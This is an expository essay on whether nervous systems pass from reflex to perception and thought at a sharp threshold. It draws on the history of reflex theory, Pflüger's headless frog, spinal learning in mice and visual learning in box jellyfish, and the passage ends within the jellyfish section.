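# From reflex to perception and thought in nervous systems, and whether there is a sharp threshold

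## What counts as reflex, perception, thought and a sharp threshold

A nervous system is a network of cells that carries signals from an animal's sense organs to its muscles and glands. When a doctor taps a patient below the kneecap, the leg kicks whether or not the patient wants it to. The patient can also see that the doctor is holding a rubber hammer, and can lie in bed that night planning a drive that avoids the roadworks. Biologists and philosophers call these reflex, perception and thought. What must a nervous system do to perceive or think, rather than merely react? And as nervous systems grew more complex during evolution, did perception or thought begin at a definite point, with nothing of the kind before it?

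The answers depend heavily on how the terms are defined, and physiologists do not agree even on "reflex". In *What do reflex and voluntary mean?*, Prochazka and colleagues (2000) describe a workshop they held in 1998 on whether "reflex" and "voluntary" are useful scientific concepts or outdated ones that science should discard. At least a thousand papers a year then used one word or the other in their abstracts.

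### The knee jerk

The textbook reflex is the knee jerk. A tendon running over the kneecap attaches the quadriceps, the large muscle at the front of the thigh, to the shin. Tapping the tendon stretches the muscle slightly, which triggers stretch receptors inside it called muscle spindles. Their signals travel along fast sensory fibres into the spinal cord and pass directly to motor neurons, the cells whose fibres run to the muscle. The motor neurons fire, the quadriceps shortens and the lower leg swings up. Only one synapse (a junction where one nerve cell acts on another) separates the sensory cell from the motor cell, and the review *Central Pattern Generator for Locomotion* describes this as the simplest and fastest reflex.

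The knee-jerk reflex is fast. *Biceps femoris late latency responses and the “notching sign” in spasticity* reports that in healthy volunteers, the muscle's electrical response began about 18 milliseconds after the tap, and the joint started to move at about 51 milliseconds. In everyday life, the same pathway opposes any sudden stretch of the quadriceps, such as from an unexpected load.

A reflex is a fast, largely fixed response that a stimulus triggers through a short nerve pathway. Physiologists call this pathway, which runs from a receptor through nerve cells to a muscle or gland, a reflex arc. Its wiring is mainly feed-forward, meaning that signals travel along it without returning to earlier stages.

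Calling a movement a reflex is a claim about the pathway that produces it, and so is calling it a sign of perception or thought. Doctors argued for decades, for example, over whether the knee jerk was a reflex. *Tendon-Reflex* (1881) reported that Augustus Waller had timed the gap between tap and twitch at two to three hundredths of a second, about the same as when he stimulated the muscle or its motor nerve directly with electricity. That seemed to leave too little time for a signal to travel to the spinal cord and back, so he concluded that the muscle was reacting on its own. *The Tendon Jerks*, published in a medical journal in 1904, still taught that these movements "are not true reflexes". Waller was wrong, but nobody could have shown it by watching the leg.

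### How the reflex became the unit of behaviour

Marshall Hall, the English physician who did most to popularise the reflex, argued in the early 1830s that reflexes belong to the spinal cord alone and mental processes to the parts above it, according to Clarac (2005) in *The History of Reflexes Part 1*. Others rejected this division. The German physiologist Johannes Müller tied reflexes to the activity of the whole brain, and in 1853 Eduard Pflüger, known for his experiments on headless frogs, credited the spinal cord with mental properties of its own. In 1855 the philosopher Herbert Spencer called the reflex the lowest form of mental life, from which "the ascent is by gradual steps" to everything more complicated.

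Ivan Sechenov, a Russian physiologist, went furthest in treating thought as a reflex. He had found that stimulating a frog's midbrain could suppress its spinal reflexes, and in 1863 he applied the idea to people. He held that every reflex has a sensory beginning, a central middle and a movement at the end. In his view, small children talk as they think, then learn with practice to hold the movement back and think silently. "A thought is the first two-thirds of a psychical reflex," he wrote, as quoted in the essay *thinking through a lens of physiology*. He added that an external stimulus starts every thought, even if the thinker never notices it. The history network INHN, in *Sechenov's re-evaluation of mental faculties and the brain*, considers this part of his account weaker because he had to postulate brain centres that damp or boost the final movement.

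A frog whose leg stays still because an experimenter is stimulating its midbrain also has the start of a reflex without the end, and nobody would say that the frog is thinking. Sechenov could answer that thought needs a *psychical* reflex, with years of memories and associations in its middle part. But then the memories and associations make the reflex a thought, and the missing movement explains only why thinking is quiet.

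*Reflex theory, cautionary tale* (Chirimuuta, 2021) reconstructs the research programme that, by the early twentieth century, treated the reflex as the basic unit of behaviour. Jacques Loeb, who worked mainly on invertebrates, held that understanding a complicated phenomenon means resolving it into simple elements, and that in the nervous system these elements are reflexes. Ivan Pavlov added a second kind, the conditioned reflex. His dogs salivated at food without training, which was an unconditioned reflex, but after he had repeatedly paired food with an arbitrary signal, such as a metronome, they salivated at the signal too. He thought that these two kinds of reflex determined all action, with no higher faculty in charge. In 1929 the psychologists Hull and Baernstein wrote that a growing number of researchers saw the conditioned reflex as the basic mechanism "of the entire mental life",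 and they proposed building a machine to test this view.

Charles Sherrington, the British physiologist whose 1906 lectures gave the theory its standard wording, was much more careful. He called the reflex arc the unit mechanism of the nervous system when it binds separate organs into one animal, and he thought that reflexes combine into walking, running and leaping. But on the next page he wrote that the *simple* reflex is probably a pure abstraction, because all parts of the nervous system are connected and none can react without affecting the rest. He kept the simple reflex as "a convenient, if not a probable, fiction".

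His own experiments gave him reason to. He worked with spinal dogs, whose spinal cord still works but is disconnected from the brain. He stimulated two spots eight centimetres apart on one dog's shoulder, each too weakly to make the dog scratch. When he stimulated both at once, it scratched, so even without the brain the response depended on more than one reflex arc. Chirimuuta points out that Sherrington also never endorsed the view that reflexes are the basis of all mental life. The doctrine of reflexes as fixed atoms belongs far more to Loeb and Pavlov than to him.

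### Why the programme failed

Chirimuuta leaves open how much the critics contributed to the decline of reflex theory. Computation replaced it as the simplifying idea of brain science in the middle of the twentieth century, and that may have mattered more than any argument. The objections are still worth reviewing because most of them apply to any attempt to explain a complicated animal through a simple one.

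Even simple reflexes vary. Physiologists once believed that nothing could modulate the one-synapse stretch reflex. According to *Central Pattern Generator for Locomotion*, they now know that an electrically evoked version of it is smaller when a person walks than when the person stands quietly, and that it changes again within each step. *Effects of Rugby Training Exposure on Knee-Jerk Reflex Magnitude* cites work in which ballet training weakened the knee jerk. Students in *A biomedical Engineering Laboratory module for exploring involuntary muscle reflexes using Electromyography* got a significantly larger response by using the Jendrassik manoeuvre, in which the subject typically hooks the fingers of both hands together and pulls.

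Reflex theorists dealt with such findings by adding factors like inhibition and facilitation. Kurt Goldstein, a German neurologist, objected in 1934 that enough of these additions left no grounds for calling one response the normal reflex and the others variants of it. He argued that the variable responses were just as lawful when all their conditions were considered. The "constant" ones looked basic only because experimenters had fixed the conditions, by surgery or by isolation. Pavlov had a special laboratory built to shut out footsteps, street cries and moving shadows, but after many repetitions two of his dogs still fell into a sort of trance and stopped responding as expected. Goldstein concluded that the leg reflexes of surgically altered animals were an "expression of experimentally produced injury" and very unlike how an animal walks over familiar ground.

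That last step goes too far, because a patient with an undamaged nervous system still has a knee jerk. The French philosopher Maurice Merleau-Ponty had a better view. He accepted that the reflex exists, as a special case of behaviour under special conditions, but denied that we can understand the rest of behaviour through it.

The philosopher John Dewey had raised a different objection in *The Reflex Arc Concept in Psychology* in 1896. In a stock example, a child sees a candle, reaches for it, gets burned and pulls back. The usual analysis divided this into light (stimulus), reaching (response), pain (stimulus) and withdrawal (response). Dewey replied that the sequence is "a circuit, not an arc or broken segment of a circle". It begins with looking rather than with a sensation of light, and the eye, head and body movements involved in looking help to determine what the child sees. The looking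 continues during the reach and steers the hand. The burn then changes what the candle looks like to the child, who now sees a light that means pain on contact. Dewey made the same point with a sudden noise, which is a different experience for someone reading a book than for someone keeping watch alone at night.

Dewey's argument fits the child better than the knee jerk, because the tap on the knee does come first and from outside. Even so, the kick shortens the muscle, which changes what the spindles signal next. Dong and Chen (2022) note in *Deweyan Reflex Arc* that cognitive scientists still often use Dewey's article.

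The best defence came from the behaviourist B. F. Skinner, who said that a reflex is nothing more than an observed correlation between a stimulus and a response, so it makes no sense to ask whether behaviour is *really* a sum of reflexes. This avoids Goldstein's complaint that simple reflexes do not exist. But such a correlation does not describe what happens between stimulus and response, which is where any difference between reacting and perceiving would have to lie.

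### Perception, thought and the model in the head

The pupil narrows in bright light. Cells in the retina respond to the light level and their signals control the iris, but nothing in that pathway represents a lamp or a window. This is an example of sensory registration, in which a state varies reliably with a stimulus and guides behaviour without representing an object in the world.

Perception goes beyond reflex because it is a sensory state that represents something in the surroundings and can do so correctly or incorrectly. If a driver at dusk brakes for a dog in the road that turns out to be a paper bag, her visual system has misrepresented the bag as a dog.

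A hammer tap triggers the knee jerk, a reaction suited to a buckling knee, even when the knee is not buckling. This need not count as an error, because the muscle spindles respond to stretch and the tap does stretch the muscle. The pathway does not distinguish stretch caused by a hammer from stretch caused by a stumble, so there is no need to say that it represents either. One test for something richer than this reflex is perceptual constancy, the capacity to register a property such as size as the same while the stimulation it causes changes.

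For comparisons across species, thought can be defined as using a representation to decide what to do or believe when the thing represented is not acting on the senses. A driver planning tomorrow's route in bed is thinking in this sense. The definition does not require language or an inner voice. It is harder to apply to simple cases such as Pavlov's dogs, which salivated at the ticking of a metronome with no food in the room. If the ticking calls up a representation of food that determines what the dog does, the dog minimally meets the definition, but not if training has merely connected the ticking to the salivary glands. The salivation looks the same in both cases, so researchers also look at stimulus independence, the degree to which an animal can call up and use a representation without the stimulus that normally causes it.

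The most influential suggestion about what the middle part of Sechenov's reflex might contain came from the Cambridge psychologist Kenneth Craik in *The Nature of Explanation* (1943). He proposed that reasoning has three steps: a person translates outside events into symbols, works from those symbols to others, and translates the result back into events, as when an engineer calculates that a bridge will hold and then builds it. Machines can do the same. Lord Kelvin's tide predictor was a set of pulleys on levers that looked nothing like the sea, but it combined oscillations so that its output rose and fell with the water level at a given place. Craik called any such device a model, meaning a physical system with a "similar relation-structure" to the process it imitates. Models are useful because they are cheaper and faster to work with than what they imitate. Shipbuilders, for example, tested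 a small *Queen Mary* in a tank before they built the large one.

Craik suggested that brains work this way too. An animal with a "small-scale model" of the world and of its own possible actions in its head can try out alternatives, pick the best and react to a danger before it arrives. This is a better account of thinking than the idea that a thought is a reflex with the end cut off, because it explains what thinking is good for and how it can go wrong. Craik admitted that there was little physiological evidence for it.

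His notion of a model is also very broad. He counted as evidence merely that volleys of nerve impulses parallel the stimuli that cause them, and a muscle spindle firing in step with a stretch would meet that standard. It is safer to reserve the term internal model for activity whose structure mirrors part of the world or body and which the animal uses to guide action. Even that is not enough for thought, because an animal might use such a model only while its senses keep supplying it with information, to steer more accurately towards something in front of it.

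Thinking about absent things also needs neural activity that can outlast a stimulus or start without it. Recurrent wiring, in which later stages send signals back to earlier ones, can produce such activity. But persistence alone is weak evidence of thought. Sherrington found that even spinal reflexes commonly continue for a while after the stimulus stops.

### Three things "there is a threshold" can mean

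People who say that there is a threshold between reflex and thought may be making any of three claims, and they need different evidence.

One meaning of "sharp threshold" is an exact line, with the capacity for thought wholly absent below it, present above it, and no unclear cases between. The voting age is a line of this kind. In a country where it is 18, a person one day short of that birthday has no vote, and the next day has a full one. Little else has to change at the line, and the new voter is practically the same person as the day before. The voting age is exact because a law made it so. Whether such a line could exist in nature for a word like "thinks" is a question for arguments about vagueness.

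Another claim is that the change is steep, meaning that capacity changes a lot over a small range of some underlying quantity. For example, traffic on a busy road flows well as the number of cars rises, until a modest number of extra cars slows it to a crawl, but no particular car turns free-flowing traffic into a jam. Similarly, what animals can do might change steeply over a small range of, say, neuron numbers, and there could still be a stretch in the middle where the right description is unclear.

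The last is that thinking systems have a different kind of organisation from reflex systems, even if evolution got from one to the other by small steps. Suppose some friends who play football on Sundays gradually acquire a fixed team, a treasurer and a set of rules, until they have become a football club. The club differs in kind from a loose group of friends because it can keep going after every founder has left. But it need not have come into being on a particular day, and for a year or two it may have been a borderline case, meaning that it was neither clearly true nor clearly false that the group was a club.

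Spencer's gradual ascent does not by itself rule out any of the three, because small steps can cross a line, add up quickly, or end in a new form of organisation. Showing that human brains and frog spinal cords are organised very differently also does not show that there is an exact line somewhere between them.

### Perceiving, thinking and being conscious

A creature is conscious if there is something it is like to be that creature. Whether it is conscious is a separate question from whether it perceives or thinks.

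An example from Descartes, which Clarac quotes, shows that being conscious of an action does not make it a thought. If a friend thrusts a hand towards your eyes as a joke, your eyes shut even though you know he will not hurt you, and you are conscious of the whole thing. Kelvin's tide predictor is the reverse case, since it used a model to make correct forecasts and nobody supposes that it felt anything. Craik guessed that matter becomes conscious when it has the right physical organisation, but he treated this as a remote speculation and did not base his account of thought on it.

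A good experiment on whether an animal perceives may provide no evidence about whether it thinks, and proof that it thinks would not settle whether it has experiences. Someone who holds that a certain sort of internal model brings consciousness with it needs evidence for that theory as well as evidence that the animal has the model.

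## The headless frog that wipes away acid

Eduard Pflüger concluded that the spinal cord has a mind of its own after observing how a headless frog wipes acid off its thigh. He published the experiment in 1853, and physiology textbooks still included instructions for students to repeat it more than fifty years later. *The Curious Case of the Decapitated Frog* (Klein, 2016) describes the usual procedure.

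The experimenter destroys a frog's brain with a needle, or cuts off the whole head, as Pflüger apparently did, and hangs the body from a hook. When he touches one thigh with filter paper soaked in acetic acid, the frog wipes the spot with a hind foot. He rinses the frog in water, waits five minutes, amputates that foot and puts acid on the thigh again. Typically, the frog now wipes with the other foot, or rubs its thigh against a surface if one is within reach. If there were only a fixed connection between that patch of skin and the first leg, the frog would wave its stump.

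Marshall Hall took ordinary wiping as evidence that reflexes are mechanical and need no will. The change of foot fits his view less well, because the frog gets the same result by a different means, and people usually take that as a sign that an animal is trying to do something.

The English biologist T. H. Huxley described an even odder case in *Has a Frog a Soul* (1870). If the experimenter draws the irritated leg up at a right angle to the frog's body, the other leg gradually rises to the same position, until it can rub the acid off. The frog has no brain and is very unlikely to have faced this problem before.

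### Which parts of the brain the frog needs

Early experimenters often did not specify how much of the brain they had removed. George Henry Lewes, an English critic and philosopher who became Pflüger's main ally in Britain, at first wrote only of "decapitated" frogs. But a frog's abilities depend on which parts of its brain remain. From front to back, these parts are the cerebral hemispheres, the optic lobes, the cerebellum and the medulla oblongata, which joins the brain to the spinal cord. By the 1870s experimenters largely agreed on the effects of removing these parts one by one, starting at the front.

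| Parts missing | What the frog still does | What it no longer does |
|---|---|---|
| Hemispheres | Sees, swallows, jumps, swims and keeps its balance | Move without prompting, or feed itself |
| Hemispheres and optic lobes | Jumps when irritated | Keep its balance in difficult positions |
| Everything in front of the medulla | Breathes, turns over when laid on its back, wipes off acid | Jump |
| The whole brain | Wipes off acid, even from a leg in an odd position | Breathe by itself, or turn over |

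The last row matters most for Pflüger's claim. In 1871 the physiologist William Rutherford reported that the full experiment, including the change of foot after the amputation, still works when the cut is below the medulla, so the spinal cord alone can produce the response.

The German physiologist Friedrich Goltz reported even more impressive feats in 1869. One of his frogs, held under water, swam towards the surface and met an upside-down jar he had put in its path. It swam back down, out from under the rim and up to the air. Another frog, without its hemispheres, hopped towards the light of a distant window when he irritated its hind legs. It went around a barrier on the way, and when he moved the barrier to block that route, it found another.

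These results give Pflüger little support. The frog at the window still had its optic lobes and could see. Klein calls the frog in the jar decapitated but doesn't say which parts of its brain were left. It was probably not a spinal frog, because a frog without a medulla does not breathe on its own. Goltz's frogs are evidence of how much an animal can do without its hemispheres, but the wiping is the best evidence of what the spinal cord can do alone.

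### A mind in the cord, or old habits?

Pflüger credited the spinal cord with consciousness and accepted the strange consequences. Huxley quotes him as saying that a kitten with a divided spinal cord has two souls, and that while the front half cries, runs, bites and scratches, the back half feels, wills and moves just as voluntarily. Lewes held a similar view but thought "consciousness" a confused term, so he wrote of sensation and volition instead. He thought an animal shows both when it chooses between means to an end. A headless frog that changes feet to wipe away acid is making such a choice, so he concluded that its spinal cord must feel and will.

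Rudolph Lotze, a German philosopher and psychologist, soon objected that the frog might have learned these movements while it still had a brain. Perhaps years of wiping had trained its nervous system to repeat them without a mind guiding them. The wiping would then look purposeful only because it is complicated.

The leg at a right angle is evidence against this. Few frogs can ever have had to clean a leg in that position, so there is no old routine for it. However, this refutes only the idea that the cord stores a separate habit for each situation. The cord might have a general rule linking the position of a leg to the movement needed to reach it, which the frog could have inherited or learned through practice. Such a rule would also work in positions the frog had never been in, so wiping a leg in a new position would not require a new decision.

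Huxley preferred to treat the spinal cord as a mechanism. He thought the word "reflex" was too crude, because it suggests that an impulse bounces back as if from a mirror. A pinprick produces a whole set of impulses, coordinated so that they pull the foot away. He compared the cord to a repeater, a watch that strikes the hour when its owner presses a button. A simple press sets off a complicated response, without any intention on the watch's part.

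Huxley also argued from human patients. If a man has a severe injury in the middle of his spinal cord, irritating the skin of his foot makes his leg pull up violently, though he feels nothing and cannot stop it. Huxley thought it safe to suppose, in the absence of evidence to the contrary, that the same is true of the frog.

To challenge those who still wanted to give the frog a soul, Huxley imagined cutting it in two just in front of the medulla and sending the halves a hundred miles in opposite directions. Each half would still behave purposefully. If the soul is in only one half, then matter without a soul can act purposefully. If it is in both, either it has been divided or it stretches across two hundred miles, and Huxley could not see how such a soul would differ from matter. He called the question of whether the frog is conscious "totally insoluble" and did not claim to have shown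 that it is unconscious.

### Lewes's dilemma

Lewes thought one argument would trap anyone who denied that the headless frog had a mind. Whatever behaviour they chose as the outward sign of sensation and will, he would find it in a headless animal. They would then have to accept that headless animals feel and will, or stop treating that behaviour as a sign. But if no behaviour is a sign of feeling and willing, they have no reason to think that a healthy frog, or their neighbour, feels or wills anything. Klein calls this the mechanist's dilemma.

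In one experiment, Lewes cut a frog's spinal cord about halfway down the back and left the brain in place. When he irritated the front of the frog, it crawled off on its front legs and dragged its hind legs. When he put acid on the hind legs, the back half tried to crawl while the front legs lay still. Lewes argued that if the hind legs' stillness in the first case proved that they had lost their will, as an observer would naturally say, then the front legs had lost theirs in the second. He concluded that each segment has its own centre of will.

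The dilemma fails because it relies on the word "any". A healthy frog does many things that a spinal frog does not, as Lewes knew. In his early work he named choice and spontaneity as two signs of will. Spontaneity meant acting from an inner impulse rather than in response to an outside stimulus. He later accepted that animals without hemispheres lose their spontaneity, and he stopped counting it as a sign.

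Lewes saw no clear way to separate spontaneous acts from reflexes. When a dog wags its tail on seeing its master, or sometimes while dreaming, people call the movement spontaneous. When a dog with a divided spinal cord wags its tail because someone tickles its belly, they call it a reflex. Yet in every case, some stimulus sets off a nerve signal that moves the tail. Lewes may have been right that there is no sharp boundary, but a frog that eats only when someone puts meat in its throat is still very different from one that catches its own flies.

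One could also keep choice as a sign of mind without crediting the spinal frog with a mind. Klein compares such a sign to a card in a library catalogue, which is a good guide to whether the book is on the shelf even if a few cards remain after their books have gone. Likewise, choosing a new means to an end could be a good guide to mind in most animals but a misleading one in spinal frogs, as long as such exceptions are rare and, ideally, someone can explain them. In the 1870s, nobody could explain in any detail how a spinal cord aims a foot.

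The dilemma is still a problem for anyone who treats flexible, goal-directed movement as proof of a mind. It also suggests that, before accepting a behaviour as proof of perception or thought, researchers should check whether an animal without a brain does the same thing.

### Why more experiments did not settle it

In a lecture in Belfast in 1874, Huxley accepted the half of the dilemma that Lewes had expected people to find intolerable. He argued that consciousness accompanies what the body does without influencing it, much as a steam whistle has no effect on the locomotive that sounds it. Philosophers call this view epiphenomenalism. It implies that the frog's behaviour is no evidence of whether it is conscious, and that even human behaviour is not under conscious control.

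Huxley still insisted that only the brain produces consciousness, since people lose it when the front of the brain is badly injured. Lewes answered that breathing stops when the medulla is destroyed, but nobody would call the medulla *the* organ of breathing, because breathing also needs lungs and blood. The injured patient also doesn't rule out a second consciousness in the spinal cord that cannot make itself known to the brain. Huxley admitted that logic could not refute someone who believed in this second consciousness, but he saw no reason to believe in something that never shows itself.

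Klein distinguishes two kinds of disagreement in this episode. Experimenters quickly agreed on which behaviours a frog loses when each part of its brain is removed, but they could not agree on whether the spinal cord is conscious. Each side had started with a different assumption about whether behaviour can reveal consciousness, and every new result fitted both. The American psychologist William James complained that such arguments could "eat each other up to all eternity".

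According to Klein, the dispute ended because physiologists who looked for mechanical explanations kept finding them. By the end of the century, most had taken Huxley's side. In 1911 the Harvard physiologist Walter Cannon gave students instructions for Pflüger's experiment and told them that purposive movements are not necessarily intended. His only support for this was a version of Lotze's old suggestion about habits.

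Klein also argues that the rival positions were conventions about how to do research, and that conventions are neither true nor false. This does not follow from the stalemate, because there may be a fact about whether a frog's spinal cord feels anything even if no experiment on frogs can reveal it. His claim that more examples of clever behaviour could not have settled the matter is more plausible. Whether the frog perceives or thinks is a different question, and knowing how the wiping works helps to answer it.

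### How the cord aims a wipe

A spot on a frog's foreleg moves with the leg. In 1980 Fukson, Berkinblit and Feldman tested whether a spinal frog allows for this when it wipes. *Three-dimensional kinematic analysis of frog hindlimb movement in reflex wiping* (Sergio and Ostry, 1993) summarises their finding that the frog can wipe an irritant off a given spot on its foreleg even after the leg's angle to the body has changed. The spinal cord must therefore combine signals from the skin with information about the foreleg's position, because the skin signals alone could not guide the hind foot to the spot.

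This sounds difficult, especially since a leg has several joints and can reach the same place in many ways. The cord seems to use a shortcut. Giszter, McIntyre and Bizzi (1989), in *Kinematic strategies and sensorimotor transformations in the wiping movements of frogs*, filmed leopard frogs and bullfrogs as they wiped their backs, some intact and some with the cord cut off from the brain. The movements were essentially the same in both groups. The further forward the irritant was, the further forward the frog placed its foot, and the relationship was close to a straight line. The joint angles followed the same sort of rule:

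joint angle = a constant + (another constant × how far forward the irritant is)

Each joint could in principle follow its own rule of this kind, independently of the others, and the foot would still reach roughly the right place.

To study the wipe in more detail, Sergio and Ostry cut the spinal cords of seven bullfrogs and collected most of their data from four. They put tiny pieces of acid-soaked blotting paper at eight positions on the back and tracked the leg with infrared markers 400 times a second. The foot first takes between a quarter and half a second to move over the back to a place near the irritant. It then draws away briefly before sweeping the paper off. The whole movement lasts very roughly half a second to a second, far slower than a knee jerk, but its parts always come in the same order.

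The frogs adjusted their aim for how far forward the paper was, but not for how far it was from the midline. They still got the paper off, because a piece further out to the side met a part of the foot nearer the ankle. Much of what looks like careful aim is therefore due to the shape of the foot. Earlier researchers had called the brief movement before the sweep "aiming", but in every frog it took the tip of the foot further from the paper on average.

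Frogs can also correct a wipe when something gets in the way. To explain how, physiologists use the idea of a force field. They stimulate one spot in the spinal cord with a fine electrode, hold the leg in one position after another and measure how hard it pushes, and in which direction, at each. The resulting map of forces is the field for that spot. When they stimulate two spots together, the forces usually add up:

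F(x) = a₁F₁(x) + a₂F₂(x)

Here x is the position of the leg, F₁ and F₂ are the two fields, and a₁ and a₂ are how strongly each is active. In theory, a few fields active at different strengths can produce a wide range of movements. However, the review *Spinal primitives and intra-spinal micro-stimulation (ISMS) based prostheses* reports that the forces did not sum in 15 to 20 per cent of trials, and that in all of those one field dominated the other.

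Kargo and Giszter (2000), in *Rapid Correction of Aimed Movements by Summation of Force-Field Primitives*, tested whether frogs build their movements this way by putting an obstacle in the path of the wiping leg. When the leg hit it, signals from the skin switched on an extra force field, which added to the fields already driving the wipe and carried the leg around the obstacle. The frog did not need to work out a new route. The strength of the correction depended on how hard the leg had hit and at what point in the wipe, but its duration was always the same.

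The change of foot in Pflüger's frog may have a similarly simple explanation. A stump cannot wipe the acid away, so the irritation continues and brings in further responses. Lewes described this effect in a frog that had kept only its medulla and spinal cord. When he touched its eye lightly, the eyelid closed. After three or four touches, the foreleg came up to push the irritant away, and if he went on, the head turned aside. A spinal cord that worked the same way would bring in the second foot when the first had failed. This is a conjecture about the amputated frog, but it shows that switching feet need not involve comparing them or choosing between them.

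### Learning without a brain

Everything described so far could depend on wiring that was in place before the spinal cord was cut, but the cord can also learn afterwards. Lavaud, Bichara and colleagues (2024) showed this in mice and identified some of the cells responsible in *Two inhibitory neuronal classes govern acquisition and recall of spinal sensorimotor adaptation*.

Aya Takeoka's team tested the mice in pairs, with the hind legs dangling and the spinal cord isolated from the brain. Whenever the first mouse's leg drooped too far, it received an electric shock. The second mouse received the same shock at the same moment, wherever its own leg was. According to RIKEN, the Japanese research institute where Takeoka works, the first mouse was holding its leg out of reach of the shocks after only ten minutes. The second mouse learned nothing. Since both mice received identical shocks, the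 difference must have come from the link between the shock and the position of the leg.

A day later the researchers swapped the roles, so that the second mouse's leg controlled the shocks. The mice that had learned on the first day still held their legs up. Their spinal cords had kept a trace of the training overnight, and that trace interfered with learning under the new arrangement.

To find the cells involved, the team used six lines of genetically altered mice, each with a different group of spinal neurons disabled. Mice lacking certain inhibitory neurons near the back of the cord, which express the gene Ptf1a, did not learn. These neurons regulate sensory signals passing through the cord and make those connected with leg position stand out. Recordings from awake mice showed that these neurons became more active during learning and stayed that way (Bichara 2024, *Two distinct inhibitory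 neuronal classes govern acquisition and recall*).

Silencing the same neurons the next day did not erase what the mice had learned. Remembering depended on another group, nearer the front of the cord. Neuroscience News' *Spinal Cord Learns and Remembers Movements Autonomously*, which reprints the study's abstract, identifies them as Renshaw cells. Motor neurons excite these cells, which inhibit motor neurons in return, so even the spinal cord contains some recurrent wiring. When the researchers silenced these cells on the second day, the mice behaved as if they had never been trained. Ordinary mice raised their legs to the safe position faster on the second day than on the first, and stimulating the cells increased that speed by 80 per cent.

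The shocks need not be painful. *Spinal dI3 neurons are involved in sustained motor adaptation* reports a similar experiment in which mice with severed spinal cords learned to hold a toe higher when the researchers stimulated only nerve fibres for light touch. The effect disappeared when the researchers silenced another type of spinal neuron.

These mice are a problem for researchers who treat learning as a mark of mind, just as Pflüger's frog was for Lewes's opponents. The result does not show that the cord represents a shock that is not occurring, because training might only have changed how strongly signals from a drooping leg drive the muscles that lift it. The memory would then be an altered reflex, and it would affect the mouse only through signals that its leg is sending at the time.

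### Does the frog perceive the acid?

The frog certainly registers the acid, since its skin responds and the response guides the wipe. The evidence that it does more than this comes from the foreleg experiment. The hind foot goes to different places for the same spot of skin, depending on where the foreleg is, so activity in the cord must reflect the layout of the body to some extent. This could generously be called a small internal model that guides action. But a few simple rules linking skin and joint signals to muscles could produce the same wipe, and the evidence doesn't require the further claim that the cord represents an irritant out in the world. The wiping is at most a borderline case of perception. It is not a case of thought, because the frog is responding to an irritant that is acting on its skin at the time.

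The frog's seemingly purposeful behavior is also much more limited than it first appears. The physiologist Michael Foster, in *Effects of Temperature on Reflex Action* (1873), started from the fact that a brainless frog pulls its leg away when only its toes are in slowly heated water but stays still when its whole body is in the water. Lewes blamed a loss of sensitivity to temperature, but Foster pointed out that removing the brain cannot be what causes the loss, or the toes would not respond either. An animal trying to avoid harm would have more reason to move when its whole body was heating up.

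Without a brain, a spinal cord can still adjust for the position of a limb, steer around an obstacle, switch to the other foot when the first fails, and learn from experience. Behaviour that looks purposeful therefore cannot alone show that an animal perceives or thinks.

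## The box jellyfish that learns without a brain

Jellyfish, sea anemones, corals and hydras have no central brain. They are cnidarians, the closest relatives of the much larger group that includes worms, insects and vertebrates. Experiments on them can show what a nervous system that never had a brain can do, which experiments on headless frogs cannot, because a frog's spinal cord evolved to work with a brain. In 2023, two laboratories reported that cnidarians show associative learning, in which an animal learns that one event goes with another. As recently as 2021, *What Behavioral Abilities Emerged at Key Milestones in Human Brain Evolution?* had concluded that they do not.

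### Nerve nets

Most cnidarians have a nerve net, a mesh of neurons scattered through a sheet of tissue, with few or no clusters or cords. Jokura and Jékely (2026), in *Revisiting nerve nets*, describe how activity can spread through some nets in every direction. In the nineteenth century, George Romanes cut the bells of jellyfish in complicated patterns and found that waves of contraction still travelled around the cuts. Researchers later found that the skin of some of these animals also conducts signals, which could explain his result. But some jellyfish neurons and synapses do transmit signals in both directions.

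A nerve net can contain separate networks, rather than being a random tangle that can only excite the whole animal at once. One example is the hydra, a freshwater polyp at most about 1.5 centimetres long. Dupre and Yuste (2017), in *Non-overlapping neural networks in Hydra vulgaris*, bred hydras whose neurons glow when active and filmed them between two thin sheets of glass. A hydra has between a few hundred and a few thousand neurons, and the method captured essentially all of them.

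Three networks of neurons run through the hydra's whole body, and no neuron belongs to more than one of them. The first, with about 37 per cent of the neurons, fires when the hydra pulls itself into a tight ball. The second is about as large and becomes active when the hydra stretches out in response to light. The third has 16 per cent of the neurons, lies in the inner layer of the body wall, and is active before the hydra squeezes itself narrower. A small local network under the tentacles fires when the hydra nods its mouth end to one side.

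The stretching network pauses while the contraction network fires, so the two seem to work against each other. All three networks also fire without any apparent stimulus, and a hydra balls itself up about every four minutes. A hydra needs only a rhythm in its nerve net to act spontaneously, though George Henry Lewes took spontaneous action as a sign of will. That rhythm means the hydra does more than react, but it isn't evidence that the hydra represents anything.

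### Steering between mangrove roots

The Caribbean box jellyfish, *Tripedalia cystophora*, is about a centimetre across. Four small clubs called rhopalia hang from its bell, each with six eyes and about a thousand neurons. According to *Setting the Pace*, a ring nerve and nerve nets carry signals between the rhopalia. Whether the animal is brainless depends partly on the definition of a brain. It has no single centre, but the University of Copenhagen's *Jellyfish are smarter than you think* calls the rhopalia "brain-like structures", and together they have more neurons than some worms with brains.

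The jellyfish hunts tiny crustaceans that gather in shafts of light between mangrove roots. It misses its prey if it turns away from a root too early, and may tear its soft body if it turns too late. According to *Visual Perception and the Emergence of Minimal Representation*, when an obstacle comes into view, the bell beats faster and the side nearest the obstacle contracts later than the rest. A thin sheet of muscle around the bell's opening bulges towards the obstacle, and the animal swims away from it. In experiments reported in *Velarium control and visual steering in box jellyfish*, animals with three rhopalia could still adjust to the direction of what they saw, but animals with only one could not.

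The jellyfish uses contrast to judge when to turn. The closer a root is, the darker it looks against the water. But rain, algae and waves change how murky the water is, so a root that looks faint may be far away one day and dangerously close the next. A jellyfish that always turned at the same contrast would often turn at the wrong distance.

### The striped tank

Jan Bielecki of Kiel University, Anders Garm of the University of Copenhagen and their colleagues tested whether the jellyfish can adjust. Science News' *These brainless jellyfish use their eyes and bundles of nerves to learn* reports that they put 12 animals in a round tank with grey and white stripes on the wall. The grey stripes were faint enough to pass for distant roots, and at first the jellyfish swam into them. Over about seven minutes, their average distance from the wall rose from 2.5 to 3.6 centimetres, and their collisions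 fell from 1.8 to 0.78 a minute. Scientific American's *These Adorable Jellyfish Show Learning Doesn’t Even Require a Brain* reports that three to five bumps were enough for the jellyfish to adjust.

The team also used two other tanks. Jellyfish in a tank with black and white stripes never hit the wall, and their behaviour did not change. Those in a plain grey tank kept bumping into the wall. This suggests that the jellyfish in the first tank had not just tired or become wary after a few knocks, since those in the grey tank should have done the same. However, a plain wall gives a jellyfish nothing visible to avoid, so the comparison cannot rule out that knocks make the animal jumpier about anything it can see.

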